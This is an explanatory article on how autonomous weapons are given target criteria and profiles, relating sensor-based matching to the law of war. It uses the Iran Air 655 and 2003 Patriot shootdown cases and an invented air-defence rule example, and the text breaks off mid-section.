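# How autonomous weapons are told what to attack, and how those target criteria are set and checked

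## How a weapon selects a target without an operator

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. To engage a target means to apply force to it, for instance by firing at it. This definition comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs how the American armed forces develop and use such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, uses almost the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

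Some of these weapons are decades old. Perhaps the best-known example, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. Landmines also fit the definition, although the US directive excludes them from its scope. According to the ICRC, armed forces now use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with a person watching who can step in. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that militaries are moving away from these practices as they widen the range of targets, build swarms and use artificial intelligence in targeting.

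Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons. Its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November they agreed to develop an international instrument within two years but did not authorize negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

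The definition requires only that the machine, once switched on, picks what it attacks. It sets no minimum of intelligence, so even a weapon triggered by a spring can meet it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and contrast it with more demanding definitions. British military doctrine of 2017, for example, reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons.

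A soldier who fires a homing missile at a particular column of tanks has selected the target, even though the missile steers itself, and the US Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. If the soldier instead releases a weapon that will attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the target, because the department's directive treats a model of tank as a general class and not a "specific target group". A United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks records the same understanding, that a system that selects among the members of a class still fits the description of an autonomous weapon even though people chose the class.

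### From activation to force

All these weapons share what Richard Moyes called the "sensor-analysis-force process" in a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles, written for the British non-profit Article 36.

A person activates the weapon in a certain place and for a certain length of time. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals around it. Software compares the measurements with a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that the machine treats as a target. If the measurements match the profile and no other setting prevents it, the weapon applies force without anyone looking at the measurements first.

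A landmine shows the process in its simplest form. The sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the force is the explosion. In Article 36's example, the whole target profile of an anti-personnel mine is "weight greater than 10kg", while an anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg. Other weapons detect the heat and shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile, and use a computer instead of a spring, but sensing, analysis and force still happen in the same order.

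Moyes compares this with an ordinary gun or bomb, where a commander judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and directs force there and then, so the weapon needs no description of the target. An autonomous weapon needs one because the commander specifies what to hit but leaves open where and when. This appeals to militaries because the weapon can strike targets whose position nobody knows, wait for targets that have not yet arrived, and react faster than a person could.

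The ICRC points out that users of a weapon that selects targets without an operator do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off a strike, exactly when and where the strike will come, or who else it will affect. They know the target description and the area and duration of the weapon's operation. The rest depends on what comes within range of its sensors.

Many autonomous weapons let an operator watch and stop an engagement. The US Department of Defense still classes them as autonomous because they will go ahead if the operator does nothing. Some act too quickly for a person to have a real chance to intervene.

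### The criteria and the profile

A target is described in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The target criteria specify in human terms what the weapon may attack, where, when and under what conditions. The target profile is the sensor pattern that represents those criteria inside the machine. According to Sari, the usual working assumption is that people set the profile beforehand and the weapon only searches for things that match it.

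In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to stop an armoured advance. The target criteria are enemy tanks in a particular valley before noon, except those whose crews have surrendered. The weapon carries a heat sensor, and its target profile is a roughly tank-shaped outline containing a warm patch of about the size and position expected for a tank's engine.

That profile holds only what the sensor can measure, and a heat sensor cannot measure whether a tank belongs to the enemy or whether its crew has surrendered. The limits of place and time can go into the weapon's settings instead. The US directive, for instance, requires that a weapon complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it otherwise stop or ask an operator for more input. For the remaining conditions, such as that no friendly tanks are in the valley and that nobody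 there is about to surrender, the commander has to rely on knowledge of the valley.

So the two descriptions pick out different sets of things, which overlap without coinciding.

| What is in the valley before noon | Meets the criteria? | Fits the profile? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank, engine running | Yes | Yes | Correct match |
| Enemy tank, engine cold | Yes | No | Missed match |
| Friendly tank of similar build | No | Yes | False match |
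| Enemy tank, engine running, crew surrendering | No | Yes | False match |
| Large farm machine at work | No | Yes | False match |

A false match is a person or object that fits the target profile but does not meet the target criteria. A missed match is one that meets the criteria but does not fit the profile. Neither requires a fault, since in every row of the table the sensor may work perfectly and the software may do exactly what its designers wrote. The errors occur because what the machine can measure differs from what people meant, which is why Moyes writes that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent".

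If designers narrow the target profile, for example by requiring a closer fit to the outline of one model of tank, fewer tractors will match, but so will fewer tanks that stand at an odd angle or behind a hedge. If they loosen it, more tanks will match, but so will more other objects. Article 36 concludes that a cruder profile calls for stricter control over the setting in which a commander uses the weapon.

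An accuracy figure for a target profile means little unless one also knows what else is in the area. Suppose there are ten enemy tanks in a valley, and a weapon detects the eight that have warm engines. If the valley is otherwise empty, all eight matches are correct. If there are also twenty-four farm machines that fit the profile, the same weapon finds thirty-two matches, of which only eight are tanks. If it fires once at a match picked at random, the chance that it hits a tank falls from certainty to one in four. In both cases, it does not detect the two cold tanks.

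Sensor patterns also represent some targets better than others. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The ICRC contrasts this with a weapon meant to attack ordinary utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape, and a better sensor would help little, because the difference is who is using the trucks and for what.

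A commander needs to know everything that can trigger the weapon, not just its intended target. The exact sensor values matter less. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, their statement is true but badly misleading, because the weapon can also attack other vehicles.

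### Decision-support systems and the stages of targeting

Much of the software that has drawn attention in recent wars is decision support. It recommends or ranks targets for people but does not itself apply force, so it is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. Sari cites Project Maven, an American programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images and marks them for analysts. By definition, a person must make at least one decision between such a system's output and any attack, though Sari notes that some of these systems leave the operator little to do but confirm. Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons may both match sensor data against a profile, and either can produce a false match, but with decision support a person has the opportunity to notice the error before anyone fires.

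Both fit into a longer process that armed forces call targeting. In the NATO version, as Sari describes it, a commander first issues guidance on what attacks should achieve. Staff then look for possible targets and develop them by identifying, locating and describing each one and working out why it matters to the enemy. The next step is validation, which checks that the target is lawful and that attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and against what its forces may use force. Validated targets go onto lists, where staff rank them and submit them for approval. Before attacking, the unit must make a positive identification, which means confirming that what it has found is the target on the list. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, forces go through a compressed version of the same steps. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only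 some tasks near the end of this process for the foreseeable future, because a weapon carries far less computing power and information than a headquarters has.

### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules come up repeatedly below. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. The ICRC sets them out as follows.

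Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected.

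The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attack is judged on the harm and advantage that the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time.

Under the principle of **precautions**, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do what is feasible to avoid, or at least minimize, harm to them. This includes target verification, the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that a target may lawfully be attacked. If attackers learn before or during an attack that the target is not lawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

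These duties fall on people, but an autonomous weapon distances them from the facts they must judge. The ICRC concludes that, because users cannot know what will trigger a strike, they must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. Users could not do that in the valley with the farm machines. In a very similar case, a weapon is set to attack a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC treats this as an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. Sari doubts that users can complete target verification at activation at all, because the duty concerns the particular object under attack, and nobody yet knows which object the weapon will find.

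## Threat, hostile intent and lawful target

A commander who writes target criteria may be asking whether something is dangerous, whether it seems about to attack, or whether the law of war permits an attack on it. People easily confuse these questions because the answer to all three is yes in cases such as an enemy missile flying towards a ship. In many other cases the answers differ, and a target profile that works well for one question can be useless for another.

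### Threat

A threat is something able and about to cause harm. Military analysts usually judge a threat by its capability, opportunity and intent. Capability is the means to do harm, such as a launcher loaded with missiles. Opportunity is the chance to use those means, such as when the launcher is within range and its crew know where to aim. Intent is what the crew mean to do. An allied destroyer sailing alongside another ship has the capability and opportunity to sink it, but nobody treats the destroyer as a threat because its crew do not intend to attack.

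Sensors reveal much more about an object's opportunity to attack than about its capability or intent, because radar measures distance, course and speed. Operators usually judge capability by identifying the type of object and looking up what that type can carry, so one wrong identification leads to many wrong assumptions. No sensor measures intent, so people infer it from behaviour, such as a turn towards the ship or radio silence, and from background knowledge, such as intelligence warnings. Software that ranks threats by numerical score has to rely on the same kinds of signs.

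### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement turn some of these judgements into permission to fire. The American standing rules date from 2005 and were still current as of the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers. The rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to keep American forces from carrying out their mission.

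Much depends on the word "imminent", which, according to the handbook, "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Personnel at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent, using all the facts and circumstances they know at the time. The definition contains no distance, speed or number of seconds that a programmer could copy. Staff have written down indicators of hostile acts and hostile intent for at least space operations, in an appendix listed in the version of the rules that the Department of Defense (2023) released under freedom of information law.

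Once someone commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent, American forces may use all necessary means in self-defence. They should try to calm the situation if time permits, but they do not have to. Their response may be more intense than the attack, as long as it does not exceed what is needed to respond decisively.

Once the appropriate American authority has declared a force hostile, units may attack its members simply for belonging to it, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The handbook describes this as a shift "from conduct to status". This makes a large difference to how an autonomous weapon's targets can be defined. A profile based on status can describe a type of object, such as a model of warplane, whereas one based on conduct has to describe a pattern of behaviour and depends on the designers having interpreted that pattern correctly.

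Hostile intent and threat can each occur without the other. An anti-tank team in a well-hidden ambush is a threat, but it has not demonstrated hostile intent until it reveals itself. A man who points an empty rifle at a patrol demonstrates hostile intent as far as the patrol can tell, although he cannot shoot anyone.

*Tackling Tough Choices* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) criticised the American rule as excessively subjective and its definition of "imminent" as too broad. A broad definition lets soldiers respond flexibly to critical threats, as Gaston (2017) acknowledges, but it can also put civilians at risk. Gaston reports that international forces in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to checkpoints or convoys, ran away when troops approached, or tended irrigation ditches and crops, because the troops took this behaviour as a sign of an imminent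 threat. A camera could reliably detect all of these behaviours, and software that classified them as hostile would repeat the soldiers' mistake.

Rules of engagement also differ from the law. According to a handbook from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, they often combine military and political policy, and they may never permit more than the law does but frequently permit less. A government may, for example, forbid attacks on certain lawful targets because of how the world would react.

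### Lawful target

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it, even in part, offers a definite military advantage. It must meet both conditions in the circumstances at the time, but it does not have to endanger the attacker. The ICRC points out that an object is not a military objective if destroying it does not yet offer a definite advantage, or no longer does.

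An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars contribute by their nature. A hill that overlooks a supply road may contribute by its location. Purpose means how the enemy intends to use an object, as with a bridge that its troops are about to cross. Use means how the enemy is using it now, as with a hotel that temporarily houses troops.

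A tank's military nature usually doesn't change from one day to the next, but a hotel occupied by troops stops being a military objective by use when they leave. An object's purpose, meaning its intended future use, is even harder to establish because it depends on the enemy's plans. When there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

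Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends first on their status. Combatants, broadly the members of a party's armed forces other than medics and chaplains, are lawful targets even when they are not fighting. They stop being lawful targets once surrender, wounds or sickness put them *hors de combat* (out of the fight).

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether they are doing so depends on their actions and their purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft makes him a lawful target while he carries it out if he means to help the enemy, but not if he steals for personal gain. Both thefts could look the same on camera. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the Protocol again requires attackers to presume that he is.

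### Five hard cases

An enemy soldier asleep in his barracks is a lawful target, although he poses no threat at that moment and shows no hostile intent. Under the American rules, a unit could not attack him in self-defence, but it could attack him if the authorities had declared his force hostile.

A fighter may also lie still because a wound has knocked him unconscious, and attacking him would be unlawful. The ICRC notes that other wounded fighters may gesture incoherently in pain or move towards enemy lines to get medical care. They are also protected if they are out of the fight. But a wounded fighter who keeps shooting is committing hostile acts, and the wound alone does not protect him.

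A farmer with a rifle has the capability to do harm and, if soldiers are within range, the opportunity, but his intent may be unclear. He may carry the rifle to guard against wolves or thieves, and while he does only that, he is a civilian whom nobody may attack. If he aims at a patrol to help the enemy, he shows hostile intent and also takes a direct part in hostilities. If he aims at it to rob it, he still shows hostile intent and the soldiers may defend themselves, but by the ICRC's reasoning about the stolen weapons, he is not taking part in the hostilities. He would therefore keep his civilian protection under the targeting rules, and the soldiers could not hunt him down the next day.

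A civilian lorry that carried shells to the front yesterday was a military objective by use during that trip. If it is carrying vegetables today, it is a civilian object again. It could still be a military objective by purpose if the enemy intends to load it with shells tomorrow, but the attacker would need evidence of that plan, and yesterday's trip alone is weak evidence. The lorry poses no threat to the attacker today, and its driver shows no hostile intent.

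A civilian aircraft flying towards a warship is normally a civilian object. Its course may give it the opportunity to do harm, but it is a threat only if it also carries a weapon or its pilot intends to crash into the ship. The ship's crew may still see hostile intent in its approach.

| Case | What a sensor could supply | What a sensor could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping soldier | Body heat, lack of movement, perhaps a uniform | Whether he is asleep or unconscious from a wound |
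| Wounded fighter | Posture, movement, a weapon nearby | Whether he is out of the fight or trying to surrender |
| Farmer with a rifle | The rifle and where it points | Why he carries it and whom he means to help |
| Lorry that carried shells | Its shape, route and perhaps number plate | What the enemy plans to do with it |
| Civilian aircraft near a warship | Course, speed, height and radio signals | The pilot's purpose |

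Better sensors would help with parts of this. For example, a scanner might detect shells under a tarpaulin. But for most entries in the last column, the missing fact is someone's purpose or plan, and a sensor can at best supply evidence from which a person might infer it.

### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the southern Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) reconstructed the events for the US military from the ship's data tapes and the crews' testimony.

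The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and flew towards the ship. The plane had left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian warplanes also used. The instruments recorded an ordinary flight. The plane flew at about 380 knots and climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was some three nautical miles from the centre of an air corridor twenty nautical miles wide. Its transponder, which answers radio queries with a code, sent a type of code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too. The radar could not show the operators the plane's size.

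The crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. They had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it flew out over the sea. Then an operator saw a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's main tracking system never recorded that code for Flight 655. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator's equipment had kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship.

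One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Rogers, the commander of the Vincennes, raised a hand to show he had heard. The ship sent repeated radio warnings but got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency because he was busy with take-off and air traffic control.

In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, although the data for his display showed it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to Rogers without checking his own display. The navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to study the crew's behaviour, and Fogarty drew on their work to suggest "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. In this account, the petty officer was convinced that the plane was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit.

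Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He later gave more than a dozen reasons for judging the aircraft hostile. Some concerned capability, such as the weapons an F-14 could carry against ships. Others concerned opportunity, mainly that the plane was steadily approaching. As evidence of intent, he cited the plane's silence, its distance from the centre of the corridor, the reported dive, the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July. The dive never happened, and the other facts were compatible with an ordinary airliner.

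Evidence that the plane was civilian carried little weight, because an attacker could have produced it too. The ship detected no fighter radar, but F-14s can fly with their radar off. The plane sent a civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft had also sent civilian codes. It was in a civilian air corridor, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote when he endorsed the findings that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in one if that confused his target. On this reasoning, the pilot could have done little to clear himself except answer the radio, turn away or fly much higher. Fogarty proposed telling Iran that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight".

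About eighteen nautical miles from the Vincennes, the captain of the frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions, and past experience. His judgement was easier because the plane was not heading for him, but the same track could still support a different conclusion.

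The Americans' first public account repeated what the crew had believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounted that Crowe had at first described the plane as diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted each of these claims.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive. He believed the crew would probably have treated an unidentified aircraft they assumed to be hostile the same way, even without the F-14 label. Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system, but that his decision was prudent and within the rules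 of engagement given what he had heard. A finding of hostile intent could therefore satisfy the rules of engagement even though the aircraft was neither a threat nor a military objective.

A fully automatic system might also have shot down the airliner. The ship's computers had its height and course right, but Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed the system could identify types of aircraft. Someone would still have had to decide which measurements justified firing. If the criterion had covered any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings, Flight 655 would have met it even if nobody had misread a screen.

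### Should machines attack only what is military by nature?

The ICRC recommends a treaty rule that would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Its main argument is that users must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, so targets should be objects whose legal status will probably be the same when the strike happens. Objects that are military by nature also tend to look less like civilian ones, which makes it easier to write a target profile for them.

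The ICRC adds that the rule would match current practice and would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed autonomous weapons for other kinds of targets. Sari expects machine learning to extend the use of these weapons to more kinds of targets and places.

Even an object that is military by nature can stop being a lawful target. Suppose a weapon searches for a certain model of enemy tank. If the attacker's own troops have captured one, its outline is the same, but a strike would now kill friendly soldiers. A tank that a shell has already burnt out contributes nothing to the enemy's military action, and hitting it again would normally bring no advantage. An abandoned tank in working order is a less clear case, because the enemy may come back for it and destroying it could still be useful.

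Designers could require a target to have a warm engine. This would exclude most wrecks and many abandoned vehicles, but not the captured tank, whose engine may also be warm.

The ICRC partly allows for this. It claims only that the risk is lower for such objects, and it requires that whatever triggers the weapon meet both parts of the Article 52(2) test at the time of the strike. A user would therefore still need to know where the front line runs and who holds which vehicles, and would have to limit where and for how long the weapon operates so that this information stays accurate.

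Within those limits, the restriction seems useful. It would rule out attacks on the lorry, the hotel and the farmer, where sensors mostly cannot detect the facts that decide whether the target is lawful. But it limits only the target criteria, and a weapon can still mistake something else for a target that meets them. The crew of the Vincennes thought they were firing at an F-14, which is military by nature, so this rule would not have stopped them.

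## Threat criteria written as rules

The oldest way to have a machine pick out threats is to set conditions on what a radar can measure, such as an object's speed and heading, and treat anything that meets all of them as a threat. Air defence has worked this way since the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, to American wartime laboratories. Radars and computers have improved since then, but the survey finds the operating principle has not changed. It counts at least 89 countries with such systems.

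Armed forces rely on rules of this kind mainly because they have so little time to judge a threat. The British Rapier system, for example, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Nobody can weigh capability, opportunity and intent that quickly, so people weigh them beforehand and write the result down as rules.

### How air defence systems classify tracks

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. Successive echoes from the same object form a track, a record of where the object has been. A computer uses the track to work out the object's speed, height and heading. According to SIPRI, air defence systems generally identify incoming threats by two simple criteria, trajectory and velocity. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human control over these systems, describes how they also check whether the track lies in a zone where the system may fire and,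 on some systems, whether the object answers an identification signal.

The first check SIPRI lists for Phalanx, the radar-guided naval gun, is whether the target is moving closer or farther away. The US Navy says Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, specifies low-flying aircraft and notes that an operator can override the gun. An aircraft's speed and course don't show which side it belongs to, so the ship's crew has to protect friendly aircraft by choosing when to let the gun fire automatically and by keeping those aircraft out of its way.

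The current version also has a camera-based sensor, which lets it engage small boats, helicopters and drones. The criteria are narrower for the Centurion, a land-based system of the same family. SIPRI reports that it can engage only incoming projectiles, apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong thing or harming bystanders is greater on land than at sea.

Such land-based guns protect bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting, summarises one speaker's account of how they avoid hitting aircraft. The system's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out "engagement zones". Once a commander activates the gun, it fires only within these zones. The speaker said that nobody had reported any collateral damage in eleven years. This claim comes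 from someone presenting the system, but it is plausible, because few other things fly like a mortar bomb and the zones stop the gun from firing at much of what might be confused with one. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome anti-rocket system was almost 90% effective but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a harder task because it has to sort many kinds of objects in skies that friendly aircraft also use. According to *Patriot*, a profile by the American think tank CSIS, it began as an anti-aircraft weapon and later gained the ability to engage ballistic and cruise missiles. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the quantities that Patriot analyses.

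Patriot also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a coded signal with a coded reply. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment may also fail to reply.

### Classification and threat ranking

Classifying a track means deciding what the object is, such as a ballistic missile or an aircraft, while ranking threats means deciding which of several objects to deal with first and whether some need no response. *Meaning-less Human Control* describes these as separate stages. The system and its operators first assess whether a track is a threat. If there are several threats, the computer then ranks them by parameters that people programmed in advance.

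The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why it helps to keep these separate. A spokeswoman for US Central Command, which ran the war, told Arms Control Today that Patriot units had destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and had not fired at six others because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). All fifteen were enemy missiles, but six were not judged enough of a threat to intercept. Trophy, a system that protects tanks, uses a similar test. According to the ICRC report, it fires at an incoming grenade or rocket only if its computer calculates that the munition would hit the vehicle.

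Ranking cannot correct a classification mistake. If the computer has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, it will rank the aircraft among the missiles and may put it first simply because it is close.

### The geometry of closest approach

Two quantities are useful for both tasks: how close an object will come to the defended point if it keeps its present course and speed, and how long it will take to reach that closest position. Both come from textbook geometry, and ships' navigators calculate them to avoid collisions.

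Let **r** be the object's position relative to the defended point and **v** its velocity. Then

time to closest approach: t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

distance at closest approach: d = |**r** + t**v**|

The dot means multiplying the eastward parts together, multiplying the northward parts together, and adding the results. If t is negative, the object has already passed its closest point and is moving away.

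Suppose a battery uses the following rule for incoming missiles. All the numbers are invented. A track counts as a missile if it

- moves at 200 metres per second or more,
- is losing height,
- will pass within 2 km of the battery,
- will do so in less than 90 seconds, and
- does not reply to an IFF signal.

A friendly aircraft is now 15 km east and 1 km north of the battery. It is flying due west at 250 metres per second and descending towards an airfield to the south-west. Its IFF equipment has failed without the pilot noticing.

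In metres and seconds, **r** is (15,000, 1,000) and **v** is (−250, 0). So **r** · **v** is −3,750,000, **v** · **v** is 62,500, and t is 60 seconds. The aircraft will then be 1 km due north of the battery. It meets all five conditions.

Every number in this calculation is correct, and the aircraft will pass 1 km from the battery in a minute if it holds its course and speed. The mistake is in the rule, because the people who wrote it assumed that anything due to pass close by is a missile. Ranking threats by time would make matters worse. A real missile 24 km away, flying straight at the battery at 300 metres per second, would take 80 seconds to arrive, so the friendly aircraft would rank above it.

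Twenty seconds later, the aircraft is 10 km east and 1 km north of the battery, and it turns left by about 37 degrees to line up with the runway. Its velocity is now (−200, −150). The same formulas give a closest approach of 5.2 km, so the track no longer fits the rule. A crew that waited would have seen the missile label disappear. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting would have used up a third of the time they had.

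### Widening the rule

The authors of such a rule also have to decide how wide to make it. Suppose that over a whole campaign the battery meets ten enemy missiles of various types and a thousand friendly flights, and that its officers can change only the minimum speed in the rule. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Minimum speed | Missiles that fit (of 10) | Missed matches | False matches (of 1,000 flights) | Share of matches that are missiles |
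|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m/s | 5 | 5 | 0 | All |
| 400 m/s | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 in 4 |
| 200 m/s | 10 | 0 | 30 | 1 in 4 |

As with the tank profile, a looser rule misses fewer targets but wrongly matches friendly objects more often. The numbers alone don't determine which row is best, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is and on what the enemy has. If the enemy has only fast missiles, the officers can raise the minimum speed without missing more of them. If they are unsure what the enemy has, they will be tempted to keep it low, since a missed missile may kill their own crew.

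### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the first shootdown.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado jet returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol that indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The track had met all the classification criteria, so they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

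#### The criteria

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met them as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

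That would have meant using criteria from a higher row in the table above, with fewer false matches. The board's argument holds if the intelligence about Iraq's missiles was accurate, because leaving out missiles that Iraq did not own would not have weakened the defense. It would have been risky if Iraq might have bought something unexpected.

#### The identification failure

Coalition aircraft could reply to IFF signals in several "modes". The Patriot battery had working equipment for sending the encrypted Mode 4 signal. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had found the IFF working before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission.

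All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is not encrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board suspected this was because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the track was friendly.

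The Tornado gave no IFF reply because of problems both on the aircraft and in the friendly unit querying it, but under the rule the missing reply counted as a sign of an enemy. The crew could not follow the procedure for a failed IFF because they did not know theirs had failed.

#### The crew

The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. This crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board judged that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, as in the invented example. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the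 day before.

The crew in Kuwait believed a display that was wrong, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread accurate data.

#### What caused it?

The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and the board listed the IFF, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the isolated battery and the planning of aircraft routes as factors.

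These accounts are compatible. The board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. But equipment fails, so a rule that relies on a radio reply to exclude friendly aircraft will sooner or later be applied to one whose radio is broken. The British explanation seems more useful because it also covers what could have saved the Tornado once its IFF had failed.

#### The second aircraft

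In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the shootings, gives a different explanation in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

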